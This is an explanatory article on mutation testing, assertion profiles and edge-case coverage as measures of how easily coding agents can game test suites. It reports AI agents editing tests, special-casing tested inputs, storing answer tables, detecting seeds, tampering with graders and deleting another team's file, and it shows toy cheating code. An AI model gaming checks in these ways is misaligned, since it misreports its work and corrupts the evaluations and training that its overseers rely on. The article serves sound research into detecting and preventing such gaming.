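# Mutation testing and test-adequacy metrics as measures of how hard a test suite is to game

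## What makes a test suite hard to game

A test suite is a set of small programs that run a piece of software and check what it does. Programmers have long used test suites to catch their own mistakes, and wanted to know how good a given suite is. One way to assess this is mutation testing, in which they deliberately damage copies of a working program in many small ways and count how many of the damaged copies fail the tests. Mutation testing is one of several test-adequacy metrics, which estimate whether a suite checks enough.

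Coding agents have given test-adequacy metrics a new use. A coding agent is an AI system, built on a large language model, that reads and edits code and runs commands with little supervision. Developers grade these agents by running tests on the code the agents submit, and often train them on the results. If the test suite accepts wrong code, the agent's score is too high, and any training on that score rewards the wrong behaviour.

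Some agents also game the tests, passing them without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking when the tests supply a training reward, and often use the term for any cheating of an automated check. The rate varies widely between models. On the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came last at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). These rates cover cheating in general, because the scenarios go beyond code tests. In one, an agent freed disk space by deleting a file that another team was using. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models which learn to reward hack in coding environments can go on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.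 Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread to wider misbehaviour in an environment of their own.

### Grading by tests

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, set the pattern for grading agents on realistic work. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each human fix, and kept only the 2,294 tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing.

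The agent receives the issue, which is a bug report or feature request, and the code from before the fix. It submits a patch, a file of edits to particular lines. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests check whether the patch solves the issue, and pass-to-pass tests check whether it has broken something unrelated, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains. The task counts as resolved if every test passes. There is no partial credit, and no person reads the code. The reference patch, which many papers call the gold patch, is the human fix that the maintainers merged.

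Later benchmarks have kept the design and, according to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), extended it to other programming languages, issues with images and longer tasks. The standard version hides the grading tests from the agent, and *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a paper on a recent repair agent, still describes SWE-bench that way. Other set-ups leave the tests visible, as in most software jobs, where programmers can read and run them.

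Training uses the same signal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns GitHub pull requests into training tasks, each with a script that determines the reward by passing or failing. The pipeline keeps a script only if it fails on the unfixed code and passes on the fixed code.

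That check involves only two programs, the broken version and the repaired one. It shows that the suite can tell them apart, but not how the suite would handle any other program an agent might submit. SWE-bench's own filter has the same limit. A median of 51 tests per task guard existing behaviour, but about 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test to check the fix itself.

### Oracles, coverage and two kinds of error

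A toy case helps to fix the terms. Suppose a function called `is_leap` returns true for every year divisible by 4, and an issue reports that it gives the wrong answer for 1900. The reference patch puts in the full calendar rule:

```
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The suite has three tests, for the years 1900, 2023 and 2024. The first is `assert is_leap(1900) == False`, which fails on the old code and passes on the new. The other two pass on both.

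A test has two parts. The first runs the program on a chosen input, here a year. The second, called the oracle, decides whether the observed behaviour is right. In the test for 1900, the oracle is the comparison with `False`. A test that called `is_leap(1900)` without checking the answer would fail only if the program crashed.

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests run, but not how well the oracle checks the results. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. None of the three years reaches `return True`, so the suite executes four of the five lines in the function body, or 80%. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes at the program's decision points that the tests produce. The function's two `if` statements have four possible outcomes, and the tests produce three, or 75%.

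Suppose a programmer forgets that years divisible by 400 are leap years and submits only the last three lines of the function. This patch passes all three tests but is wrong about the year 2000. It is a false acceptance, meaning a wrong program that passes the suite. Coverage of the submitted code doesn't reveal the error, because the tests execute every line and branch of the shorter program, and coverage doesn't count code that was never written.

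A false rejection occurs when a correct program fails the tests. If a fourth test required the exact wording of an error message that the issue never mentioned, a correct `is_leap` with a different message would fail. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a real source of the same error. Its prompt instructs models not to modify the tests because the project's own tests do the grading, and without that instruction a model that reorganised the code in a conceptually correct way could fail.

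It is not rare for benchmark tests to reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. This figure does not hold for the whole set, because the audit covered only the suspicious tasks. For SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken. Some of their tests enforce details the prompt never specified, and others check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass.

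The Qwen Team points out that, in training, a false acceptance reinforces incorrect behaviour and a false rejection penalises correct behaviour. A suite that failed every solution would never accept wrong code, but it would be useless. So evidence that a suite is hard to game has to come with evidence that it accepts correct solutions, including ones that look nothing like the reference patch.

### Where passing wrong code comes from

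Forgetting the 400-year rule is an honest mistake, because the author was trying to solve the issue and the error did not depend on which tests exist. The suite catches such a mistake if one of its inputs makes the program return a wrong result and the oracle checks the part of the result that is wrong.

Selection can fill a set of accepted programs with wrong ones even if nobody tries to cheat. Suppose a developer collects many attempts at a task and keeps those that pass. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are correct, let *a* be the share of wrong attempts that pass, and assume that every correct attempt passes. The share of wrong code among the attempts that pass is then

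(1 − *p*)*a* / ((1 − *p*)*a* + *p*).

If a suite passes 5% of wrong attempts (*a* = 5%) and half of all attempts are correct, about 5% of the passing code is wrong. On a hard task where only 2% of attempts are correct, 71% of the code that passes the same suite is wrong. Reinforcement learning applies this filter repeatedly, so a wrong approach that passes occasionally can become frequent.

Much training data is made by keeping runs whose patches pass the tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined runs from a public set of 5,016 that had been selected this way and used to train a coding agent. Some of the patches were wrong. One left a registry that loads only 400 of its 589 lexers (components that split source code into tokens), which looks like an honest mistake. Another looks deliberate, because it makes an exception for the exact path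 that the test checks.

That last patch is code written with knowledge of the tests. In the toy case, it would be the old function with a line added at the start to return false if the year is 1900. Rajan also asked a language model to produce such patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One of them behaved differently only when it found a test function among its callers. Another set its encryption variables only for the exact file names in the test.

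Agents write code like this without being asked. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the task description, for example by changing one expected value from 2 to 3. They told agents to follow the description over the tests and not to edit the tests. No solution that followed the description could pass, so they counted every pass as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a single altered value, but only 2.9% of the equivalent tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter problems. Some agents edited the tests anyway. Others special-cased the tested inputs, counted calls so that they could return different outputs for the same input, or changed how the test's comparison behaved.

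Cheating rates varied widely with the prompt and with access to the tests. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench, hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but somewhat reduced honest performance on the original tasks. These models date from 2025, but the behaviour has persisted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents running on six frontier models cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted.

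All of this concerns how prone agents are to gaming tests. Every altered suite in ImpossibleBench is impossible to pass honestly, so the experiment compares models, prompts and levels of access. To learn how hard different suites are to game, we would need to keep the agent fixed and vary the tests.

No finite test suite with fixed inputs is safe in principle from an author who can read it, because a table of the tested inputs and expected answers will pass. Randomly generated inputs help less than one might hope. In the training data that Rajan examined, one patch detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. Suites can still differ in how much work such a patch takes and in whether an agent finds it easier than solving the problem.

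### Tampering with the grader

An agent can cheat by changing the test files or interfering with the program that runs them, so that the grade no longer depends on what the submitted code does. No measure of test quality detects this, and even a suite that rejected every wrong program would not prevent it.

Evaluators can make a test suite harder to game by keeping the grader out of the agent's reach, restoring the original tests before scoring, and logging what the agent does. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests. Special-casing still occurred because it doesn't require write access to the tests.

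A test suite can't catch an agent that retrieves the published fix, because the code is right and a good suite should accept it. Only the record of the run shows the cheating. The Qwen Team reviewed the runs of one of its models and found interference with the evaluation machinery in 8.25% of them and with the tests' oracles in 3.69%. Both groups passed less often than the average of about 60%, probably because the team had already fixed the obvious loopholes. The 4.32% of runs that retrieved solution material passed 72% of the time. The team then added a monitor that checks each run's log and cuts the reward for suspicious runs. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed while triggering the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%.

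The most common behaviour in the same review was overfitting to visible tests, which occurred in 30% of runs. The Qwen Team groups it with tampering, but it is treated separately here because a stronger suite can reject an overfitted patch. It is unclear how much extra tests help expose cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark in which agents can easily hardcode answers or edit test files, compared several detectors. A language model acting as judge caught the unambiguous cases well, and held-out tests improved on it only minimally.

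### What a measure would have to predict

Tampering aside, a test suite is harder to game when fewer wrong programs from a given source pass it. A metric computed from the suite measures this if suites with better scores have lower pass rates for those programs. To be worth computing, the metric should predict the pass rate better than the number of tests or plain coverage does, and it should keep predicting it once people or training procedures start to optimise for the metric.

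How often wrong patches pass a test suite depends on where they come from. Honest mistakes do not change when somebody adds a test. Selection draws on the same mistakes but gives them many more chances to pass. An author who sees the tests adapts to each new one, so the passing rate then depends on both the suite and the attacker. Researchers can express it as a hackability rate, the share of tasks for which a given attacker finds a passing patch that behaves differently from the reference patch. In Rajan's audit, a stronger attacker raised that rate from 22.4% to 57.8% on the same 49 tasks. A metric could work well for honest mistakes and still be of little use for predicting how a suite holds up against selection or an adaptive author.

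Three metrics are candidates for measuring how hard a test suite is to game. The mutation score is the share of deliberately damaged copies of a correct program, called mutants, that fail at least one test. An assertion-type profile gives the proportions of weak and strong assertions in a suite, where a weak one might check only that a result exists and a strong one that it equals a particular value. Edge-case coverage counts the kinds of boundary or unusual input that a suite includes, such as null, zero or an empty list.

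They disagree on the leap-year suite. All three of its assertions compare exact values, so its profile is as strong as possible. A generic list of edge cases would include year zero or a missing value, and would probably not lead anyone to test the year 2000. Mutation testing would, because the three tests still pass when the 400-year rule is deleted from the reference patch. With a fourth test, for 2000, the suite rejects that mutant and the honest mistake it resembles, along with every other mutant made by deleting a rule or reversing a comparison. But the patch that makes an exception for 1900 and otherwise keeps the old code passes all four tests, even though it is wrong about 1800 and 2100.

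## How mutation testing works and what it assumes

Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace mutation testing to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971. A tool generates the mutants automatically, so making many of them takes little effort. But mutants are only one kind of wrong program. Whether a suite that rejects them would also reject a badly confused patch, or one written just to pass the tests, depends on assumptions that the method's inventors stated.

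### From program to score

The tester starts with a program that passes its tests. For a coding benchmark, this would be the code base with the reference patch applied. The tester then picks mutation operators, which are fixed rules for changing code. An operator might swap one comparison for another, replace `or` with `and`, or add one to a number. An early system for Fortran had 22 operators, according to Jia and Harman. A tool applies each operator wherever it fits, one change at a time, and each change yields one mutant.

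The tool then runs the suite on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed the mutant; otherwise the mutant survives. Some survivors are equivalent mutants, which behave like the original on every valid input, so no correct test can kill them. DeMillo (1980), in *Mutation Analysis as a Tool for Software Quality Assurance*, subtracted these from the denominator:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

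Suppose a shop ships an order free if the total is at least 50 or the buyer is a member, and otherwise charges 5:

```
def shipping(total, member):
    if total >= 50 or member:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The table gives the charge that this program and six mutants compute for three orders by non-members. Bold marks a wrong charge.

| Program | Total 80 | Total 10 | Total 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
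| Original | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| "at least" becomes "more than" | 0 | 5 | **5** |
| "at least" becomes "less than" | **5** | **0** | **5** |
| `or` becomes `and` | **5** | 5 | **5** |
| 50 becomes 51 | 0 | 5 | **5** |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | **1** | 5 | **1** |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | 0 | **6** | 0 |

Suppose a suite tries only the orders for 80 and 10, and asserts only that the result is not `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The two orders take the `if` both ways, so branch coverage is 100%. All six mutants return a number, so they all survive and the score is 0 of 6. If the tests assert the exact charge instead, they kill four mutants. The other two shift the threshold slightly, and neither order is close enough to the threshold for its charge to change. A third test, for an order of exactly 50, kills both and raises the score to 6 of 6.

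A program that ignores membership still passes, because all three buyers are non-members. None of the six mutants deletes the membership condition, so the suite gets a perfect score even though it doesn't test that condition. An operator that deletes conditions would have exposed the gap, and a test for a member who spends 10 would close it. A mutation score depends on the operators used, so scores from different sets of operators are not comparable.

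Definitions also differ on what counts as a kill. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, count a mutant as killed if its output differs from the original's on some test. *Introduction to Mutation Testing*, the manual of the mutation tool Mull, requires a test to fail. Under the looser rule, the suite that asserts only "not `None`" scores 4 of 6, although it would accept all six mutants as submissions. A grader acts only on passes and failures, so the stricter rule is relevant here.

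The denominator varies too. The formula in the *Frequently Asked Questions* for Stryker, another tool, divides by all valid mutants, including those in code that no test executes. It counts a mutant that runs until the time limit as detected and leaves out mutants that cause errors. A common alternative divides only by covered mutants, which Stryker's *Mutant states and metrics* defines as detected mutants plus survivors that some test executes. If the shipping suite had only the exact-value test for 80, it would kill three mutants and never execute `return 5`. Its score would be 3 of 6 by the first formula and 3 of 5 by the second. The covered-only score is useful for judging assertions, but it underestimates how easily wrong code passes, because errors in code that no test executes also pass.

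### What it takes to kill a mutant

Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2019), in *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis*, list four conditions that must all hold before a test detects a change. In the shipping example they work like this:

1. The test reaches the changed code. An order for 80 never gets to `return 5`, so it can't kill the mutant that returns 6.
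2. The program's state differs after the change. An order for 80 does reach the mutant comparison `total > 50`, but the comparison is true in both versions.
3. The difference reaches the output. For a member who spends exactly 50, the mutant comparison is false where the original is true. Membership then makes the whole condition true anyway, and both programs return 0.
4. An assertion checks the part of the output that is wrong. The mutant that returns 1 satisfies "not `None`".

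Coverage measures only the first condition. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) distinguishes weak mutation testing, which requires only the first two conditions, from strong mutation testing, which also requires the difference to reach the output. Ammann and Offutt added the last condition to an older three-part model. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) explains that most of a program's final state can be wrong while the oracle checks only a part that is right.

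Vera-Pérez and colleagues studied why tests miss changes in code they execute. They used crude mutants that empty a whole method and, if the method must return something, return a constant. In their example, three tests for a small class execute every method but detect only three of seven such changes. One test asserts that two empty sets are equal, so an `equals` method that always returns true passes, and an agent could submit that method as its solution and pass too.

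They then examined 312 such changes that the suites of 15 real projects had missed. In 63% of cases, the existing inputs already produced a different program state, but the difference had no visible effect or no assertion checked it. The other cases needed new inputs. Because the sample contains only misses, it doesn't show how often suites miss a change. It does suggest that many gaps would close if the tests checked more of what they already execute.

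### Equivalent and redundant mutants

Changing "at least 50" to "more than 49" makes no difference if totals are whole numbers. No test can then kill the mutant, so it should not count against the suite. If totals can include cents, a test with a non-member's order for 49.50 kills it. The tester therefore has to know which inputs are valid before deciding whether a mutant is equivalent. *Mutation testing for the agentic era*, a 2026 article by the security company Trail of Bits, gives a similar example in which changing `x > 0` to `x != 0` has no effect when `x` can't be negative.

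No algorithm can decide for every program whether a mutant is equivalent to the original. Suppose the changed line comes after a call to some arbitrary routine. The change matters only if that routine finishes, so a general method for detecting equivalent mutants would also decide whether any given routine finishes. That is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) concluded that, for ordinary programming languages, no tool can always produce inputs that separate a program from every non-equivalent alternative. With such a tool, anyone could decide equivalence by running two programs on those inputs and comparing the results.

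In practice, people either check by hand whether surviving mutants are equivalent to the original program or leave them unchecked. If "more than 49" is added as a seventh mutant and totals are whole numbers, that mutant is equivalent, so the best possible suite scores 6 of 7, or 86%, until someone removes it. Equivalent mutants have little effect on comparisons between two suites for the same program, because the same mutants lower both scores. They matter more when comparing benchmark tasks, since one program may have many more of them than another.

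A surviving mutant that is not equivalent to the original program may still be correct. Suppose the issue text had been "free shipping on large orders, around 50 and up". A test at exactly 50 would kill the "more than" mutant, but it would also reject submissions that the text allows. Mutation testing treats the original program as the definition of correct behaviour. For the same reason, Trail of Bits warn that an AI agent told to write tests for surviving mutants may write tests that treat an existing bug as expected behaviour.

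Redundant mutants distort the score in the other direction. One mutant subsumes another if every test that kills it also kills the other. In the shipping example, only a non-member's order for exactly 50 kills the "more than" mutant, and that order also kills every other mutant except the one that returns 6, which requires a non-member's order below 50. These two mutants subsume the remaining four. If only these two count, the suite that killed four of the six mutants scores 1 of 2, or 50% instead of 67%, because three of the mutants it killed were subsumed. Okun, Black and Yesha (2004) proved that a similar hierarchy holds among classes of faults in logical expressions, so a test generator can ignore some classes.

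Trimming the tests in the same way would be a mistake. The tests for orders of 50 and 10 kill all six mutants between them, so the test for 80 adds nothing to the score. But without it, a program that ships free only when the total is exactly 50 would pass. In *The Theory of Composite Faults*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce report Wah's theoretical finding that cutting a suite to the minimum raises the risk of missing faults in combination.

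### Running cost

Each mutant can require a full run of the test suite. In an example from Trail of Bits, running a five-minute suite on 1,000 mutants takes 83 hours. Larger programs can take even longer because, according to DeMillo, the number of mutants tends to grow roughly with the square of the program's size.

Testing only a random sample of the mutants saves a great deal of work. In an experiment DeMillo describes on six Cobol programs of 100 to 700 lines, tests written to kill a random tenth of the mutants killed at least 99% of the full set. Other shortcuts use the structure of the code. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), a study from Google, describes a system that shows developers at most one mutant per line. One of Trail of Bits' tools starts with drastic changes, such as disabling a line, and skips the subtle ones if the tests still pass. Skipping mutants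 saves time and loses little when the aim is to find gaps in the tests, but it changes the denominator of the percentage killed, so that percentage means something different.

### The competent programmer hypothesis

Even if a mutation score were exact and easy to compute, it would cover only programs that differ from the original by one small change. In 1978, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward gave two reasons to think the score is evidence of more than that. One is the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that programmers write code that is correct or nearly so.

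Tests on a few inputs can't in general prove that a program is correct on all inputs. Budd and colleagues used the hypothesis to support a weaker conclusion, that a program passing suitable tests is either correct or "pathological". They called a program pathological if it wasn't written by a competent programmer with a good understanding of the task.

The same logic applies to grading. Let *R* be the reference patch and *N* a set of programs close to *R*. Suppose the test suite kills every program in *N* that is not equivalent to *R*. Then any submission in *N* that passes must be equivalent to *R*, but this result proves nothing about submissions outside *N*.

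It is unclear how often wrong submissions contain only the small mistakes that mutation testing assumes. *Mutation Analysis with Execution Taints* (2024) describes these mistakes as slips in transcribing a programmer's mental model into code. For human programmers, Gopinath and colleagues cite earlier work in which 90% of fixes changed fewer than about ten tokens, the words and symbols of a programming language. Those fixes are small, but most mutants change only one token. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) called the evidence for the hypothesis inconclusive, and Hamidi and colleagues report that mutants are a poor guide to the faults that language models introduce.

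Code written just to pass the tests doesn't fit the model. When an agent special-cases the tested inputs, the code does what the agent intended, so there is no slip in transcription. Such a program is pathological in Budd and colleagues' sense, and they excluded pathological programs from the start.

Selecting programs by whether they pass the tests undermines the hypothesis in a less obvious way. DeMillo presented the mutation score as evidence that a software vendor could give a customer. To be useful, the tests need only distinguish the program from versions containing the errors that this vendor is most likely to make. If the vendor tries many programs and delivers the first one that passes, the errors most likely to reach the customer are the ones the tests miss. Each program may have been an honest attempt that came close to correct, but this selection favours the kinds of error that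 the mutation operators left out.

Budd and colleagues ran one adversarial experiment, in which they asked an expert to "beat the system" on 11 programs with 25 known errors in total. The expert, who knew the errors and the mutation system well, had to find test inputs on which the incorrect program gave right answers but every non-equivalent mutant of it failed. This was impossible for 20 of the 25 errors, including a leap-year rule that accepted every multiple of four. Branch testing would have caught only 8.

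The system caught 11 of 12 wrong computations but missed the only error of the type "missing clause in predicate", the same type as in the shipping program that ignores membership. Budd and colleagues blamed their choice of operators and expected better ones to catch many of the missed errors. The sample was small, and one person did most of the attacks. The expert attacker chose the tests and could not change the program, whereas a coding agent writes the program and faces fixed tests. The result therefore shows that a high mutation score is hard to fake for a given wrong program, but it doesn't show that it is hard to write a wrong program that passes a given suite.

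### The coupling effect

The other assumption, called the coupling effect, is that tests sensitive enough to detect all simple faults in a program will also detect most complex ones. If it holds, the tests will usually catch a wrong program even when it contains several simple faults instead of one.

Offutt made the idea precise by defining a simple mutant as one with a single syntactic change and a complex mutant as one with several. Jia and Harman report that in Offutt's experiments on small programs, tests that killed the simple mutants also killed over 99% of mutants with two or three changes.

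DeMillo's paper gives figures for the six Cobol programs. For each program, the experimenters wrote tests that killed every non-equivalent simple mutant, then ran them on mutants with two changes. Among 300,000 random pairs of changes, only 7 non-equivalent mutants survived. Among 60,000 correlated pairs, 23 survived. Both rates are tiny, but the second is about 16 times the first. Nearly all the survivors in both groups came from two of the six programs, so the ratio is rough. The difference fits the view that related faults are more likely to mask one another.

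Gopinath and colleagues offered a theory of why one fault rarely hides another. In a program split into two stages, a fault in the first stage can make it pass a wrong value to the second. If a test detects this fault when it occurs alone, a fault added to the second stage hides it on that test only by turning the wrong value into the right final output.

Let the second stage have *m* possible inputs and *n* possible outputs. There are *n*^*m* functions it could compute. Exactly *n*^(*m*−1) of them give the right final output for that one wrong value, because the other *m* − 1 inputs are free. If every function is equally likely, the chance that the test still detects the fault is

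1 − *n*^(*m*−1) / *n*^*m* = 1 − 1/*n*.

If a function has a million possible outputs, a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of being hidden by accident on any one test. If the function returns only yes or no, as `is_leap` does, that chance is one half, so assurance requires many tests.

The formula assumes that the program always returns a value, that inputs and outputs are finite, and that the two faults fall into separate stages. Some faults interact too closely to be separated this way. If a line swaps `x` and `y`, reversing only one of the names produces a visible error, but reversing both leaves the values unchanged. Gopinath and colleagues treat such a combination as a new fault that the tests must catch separately.

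Real code is not a random draw from all functions, so they also tested the prediction on 25 Apache software libraries. They undid past changes, kept the reversals that broke tests, and combined them in random pairs. Over 99% of the tests that had failed on the separate faults still failed on the combination. In the mathematics library they combined up to 64 reversals at once, and the share was still about 99%. These results support coupling more strongly than Offutt's experiments because the faults came from real development rather than mutation.

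In all of these studies, though, the faults came together by chance. A shipping program that charges everyone 5 fails the tests for totals of 80 and 50. If its author adds a line that returns 0 when the total is exactly 80 or 50, the program passes but is still wrong for almost every large order. The formula gives the odds that a random second change would hide the first error, so it doesn't apply when the author chooses the second change to hide that error on exactly the tested inputs.

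Coupling can be proved if the programs an author can write are restricted enough. Budd and colleagues proved it for decision tables, which list combinations of yes-or-no conditions and the actions to take for each. Inputs that distinguish a table from its simple mutants also distinguish it from every other table with the same conditions and actions. At most two tests per table entry are enough, although *n* conditions allow up to 2^*n* inputs. The proof needs further assumptions, among them that no two rules prescribe the same actions. Above all, it requires every possible submission to be a table of this form, so it doesn't cover a coding agent that can submit any program.

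### Programs that store the answers

With that freedom, an author who knows the tests can pass any fixed suite of input-output tests by submitting the table of stored answers described earlier. The program can return anything at all for other inputs. For the shipping suite that killed all six mutants, this is enough:

```
def shipping(total, member):
    answers = {80: 0, 10: 5, 50: 0}
    return answers.get(total, 5)
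```

The program charges 5 for every total that is not in the table, so it charges the wrong amount for a non-member who spends 60 and for most orders by members. A high mutation score does not prevent this, because the table could pass even a suite that kills every mutant any operator can produce. An extra test that raises the score only forces the author to add one more entry to the table.

*Toward a theory of test data selection*, a 1975 paper by Goodenough and Gerhart, proves that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors when the tests are known to be reliable. No fixed set of tests is reliable in that sense against an author who can read the tests and submit any program.

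The obvious defense is to keep the test inputs from the program's author, either by hiding the tests or by drawing fresh inputs after the code arrives. If a program is wrong on a share *e* of the inputs and the grader draws *k* of them independently, the program passes with probability (1 − *e*)^*k*. If the grader draws orders by non-members with whole totals from 1 to 100, the table program is wrong on 49 of the 100 totals and passes ten draws about 0.1% of the time.

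Fresh inputs are much less effective at catching errors that affect few inputs. The leap-year patch that omits the 400-year rule is wrong about one year in 400. It passes 60 randomly drawn years 86% of the time, while a single fixed test for the year 2000 always catches it. Mutation testing is good at identifying inputs like the year 2000, so the two methods complement each other. An adaptive author can still evade both with code that misbehaves only on rare inputs that mutation testing doesn't identify.

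A fresh input also needs an oracle, because nobody has written down the expected answer. The grader can compare the output with the reference patch's, but this rejects correct programs that behave differently where the task leaves a choice. Property-based tests avoid this by checking a general rule that every right answer must obey, such as "for the same buyer, a larger order never costs more to ship". This is a weaker check. However many orders the grader tries, that rule kills only one of the six shipping mutants, the one with the reversed comparison, and a program that ships everything free also passes. More rules would make the check stronger, but a set of rules that determined the charge for every order would amount to writing the function again.

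The test inputs must also stay hidden. A random generator with a known seed produces the same inputs every time, which is how the seed-detecting patch that Rajan found could work. Each pass or failure also reveals something about the tests, so over many rounds of reinforcement learning, a fixed suite can shape a model's code even if the model never reads a test.

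## Judging tests by their assertions and edge-case inputs

Reading the tests takes much less computation than running them on every mutant. A static analyser, which examines source code without running it, can classify the assertions and list the unusual inputs in hundreds of thousands of test files. But it works only from an assertion's wording, and two similarly worded assertions can reject very different amounts of wrong code.

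### Building an assertion-type profile

To compare tests written by people with tests written by coding agents, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, built an analyser for Python. It works in four steps:

1. It parses a test file into a syntax tree, in which every function, call and value is a separate node.
2. It goes through each function whose name starts with `test_` and collects the calls to assertion methods, such as `assertEquals` (now spelled `assertEqual`).
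3. It looks up each method in two lists. Weak assertions check that a value exists, is true or has a certain type. Strong ones check that it equals or exceeds another value, or that the code raises a particular error. A method on neither list counts as unrecognised.
4. It works out what percentage of the recognised assertions is weak and what percentage is strong.

The method `assertTrue` is handled separately because its strength depends on its argument. It is weak if the argument is a plain variable and strong if the argument is a comparison, a calculation or a function call.

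The table applies these rules to a program whose right answer is 6, where `x` is the answer it gives.

| Assertion | Class | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| `assertIsNotNone(x)` | Weak | Every value except `None` |
| `assertTrue(x)` | Weak | Every number except 0 |
| `assertTrue(x > 5)` | Strong | Every other number above 5 |
| `assertTrue(is_valid(x))` | Strong | Whatever `is_valid` accepts |
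| `assertNotEquals(x, 0)` | Strong | Every value except 0 |
| `assertEquals(x, 6)` | Strong | No wrong answer |
| `assertIn(x, [6])` | Weak | No wrong answer |
| `assert x == 6` | Not recognised | No wrong answer |

The strong and weak classes are a poor guide to what an assertion rejects. "x is greater than 5" counts as strong, although it accepts every wrong value above 5. `assertNotEquals(x, 0)` also counts as strong, but it rejects less than the weak `assertTrue(x)`, which fails on `None` and empty text as well as on 0.

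The last row matters most in practice. Many Python projects use the test framework pytest, where programmers write a plain `assert` statement instead of calling a method. The analyser collects only calls, so it would find no assertions in the leap-year suite, even though every test there compares exact values.

### Counting edge-case inputs

The same analyser counts edge cases. For each call inside a test, it compares the arguments with a short list of literals (values written directly in the code): `None`, `0`, `-1`, an empty string, and an empty list or dictionary. A file's variety score is the number of different kinds it contains. A file that calls `parse(None)` ten times scores 1, while a file that calls `parse(None)` once and `parse("")` once scores 2.

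This method misses any edge case passed through a variable. If a test sets `items = []` and then calls `total(items)`, the analyser finds only a variable name in the call. Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge that a file could cover every edge case this way and still score 0.

The method can also overcount, because its rule covers every call in a test, including assertions. It counts `assertEquals(count, 0)` as a zero input, although 0 is the expected result rather than an input to the program.

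### Agent-written and human-written tests compared

Jhanglani and colleagues ran the analyser on 24,941 human-written and 179,732 agent-written test files from pull requests in open-source projects. People may have edited some of the agents' files before merging them. The main figures come from comparing the human files with a random sample of 24,941 agent files, but the full set gives nearly the same results.

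| Measure | Human | Agent (sample) | Agent (all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files with recognised assertions | 1,730 | 4,046 | 29,353 |
| Strong assertions | 88.08% | 85.37% | 85.70% |
| Unrecognised assertions | 1.46% | 11.58% | 10.93% |
| Edge-case variety | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Null inputs | 8.3% | 13.4% | 13.0% |
| Zero inputs | 11.2% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Empty collections | 8.1% | 14.9% | 15.0% |
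| Empty strings | 4.1% | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| Negative inputs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The shares of strong assertions differ by less than three percentage points, and even that difference means little because the analyser recognised assertions in only 7% of the human files and 16% of the agent files. Jhanglani and colleagues concede that a direct comparison is invalid because the analyser failed to parse pytest-style assertions. The 88% figure describes only the small minority of human files that call assertion methods.

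They interpret the unrecognised assertions as a sign that agents often misspell or invent method names. That may be right, but the category also includes helper methods that projects define themselves, which can be very strict. Running the tests would distinguish the two, since a call to a nonexistent method fails immediately, but the study only parsed the files to assess assertions and edge cases.

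The rates for the five kinds of edge-case input add up to the variety scores, 0.62 in the agent sample and 0.32 in the human files. So each rate is a share of all files, and the average file in either group contains less than one kind of edge case. The scores do not adjust for length, although a longer file has more chances to include each kind.

The 0.0% for negative inputs almost certainly comes from the analyser. Python's parser represents `-1` as a minus sign applied to the constant 1, so a search for the constant −1 never finds anything. The paper treats the result as a blind spot that people and agents share. Assertion style may also explain part of the gap in zero inputs, because the analyser counts the zero in `assertEquals(count, 0)` but not in `assert count == 0`.

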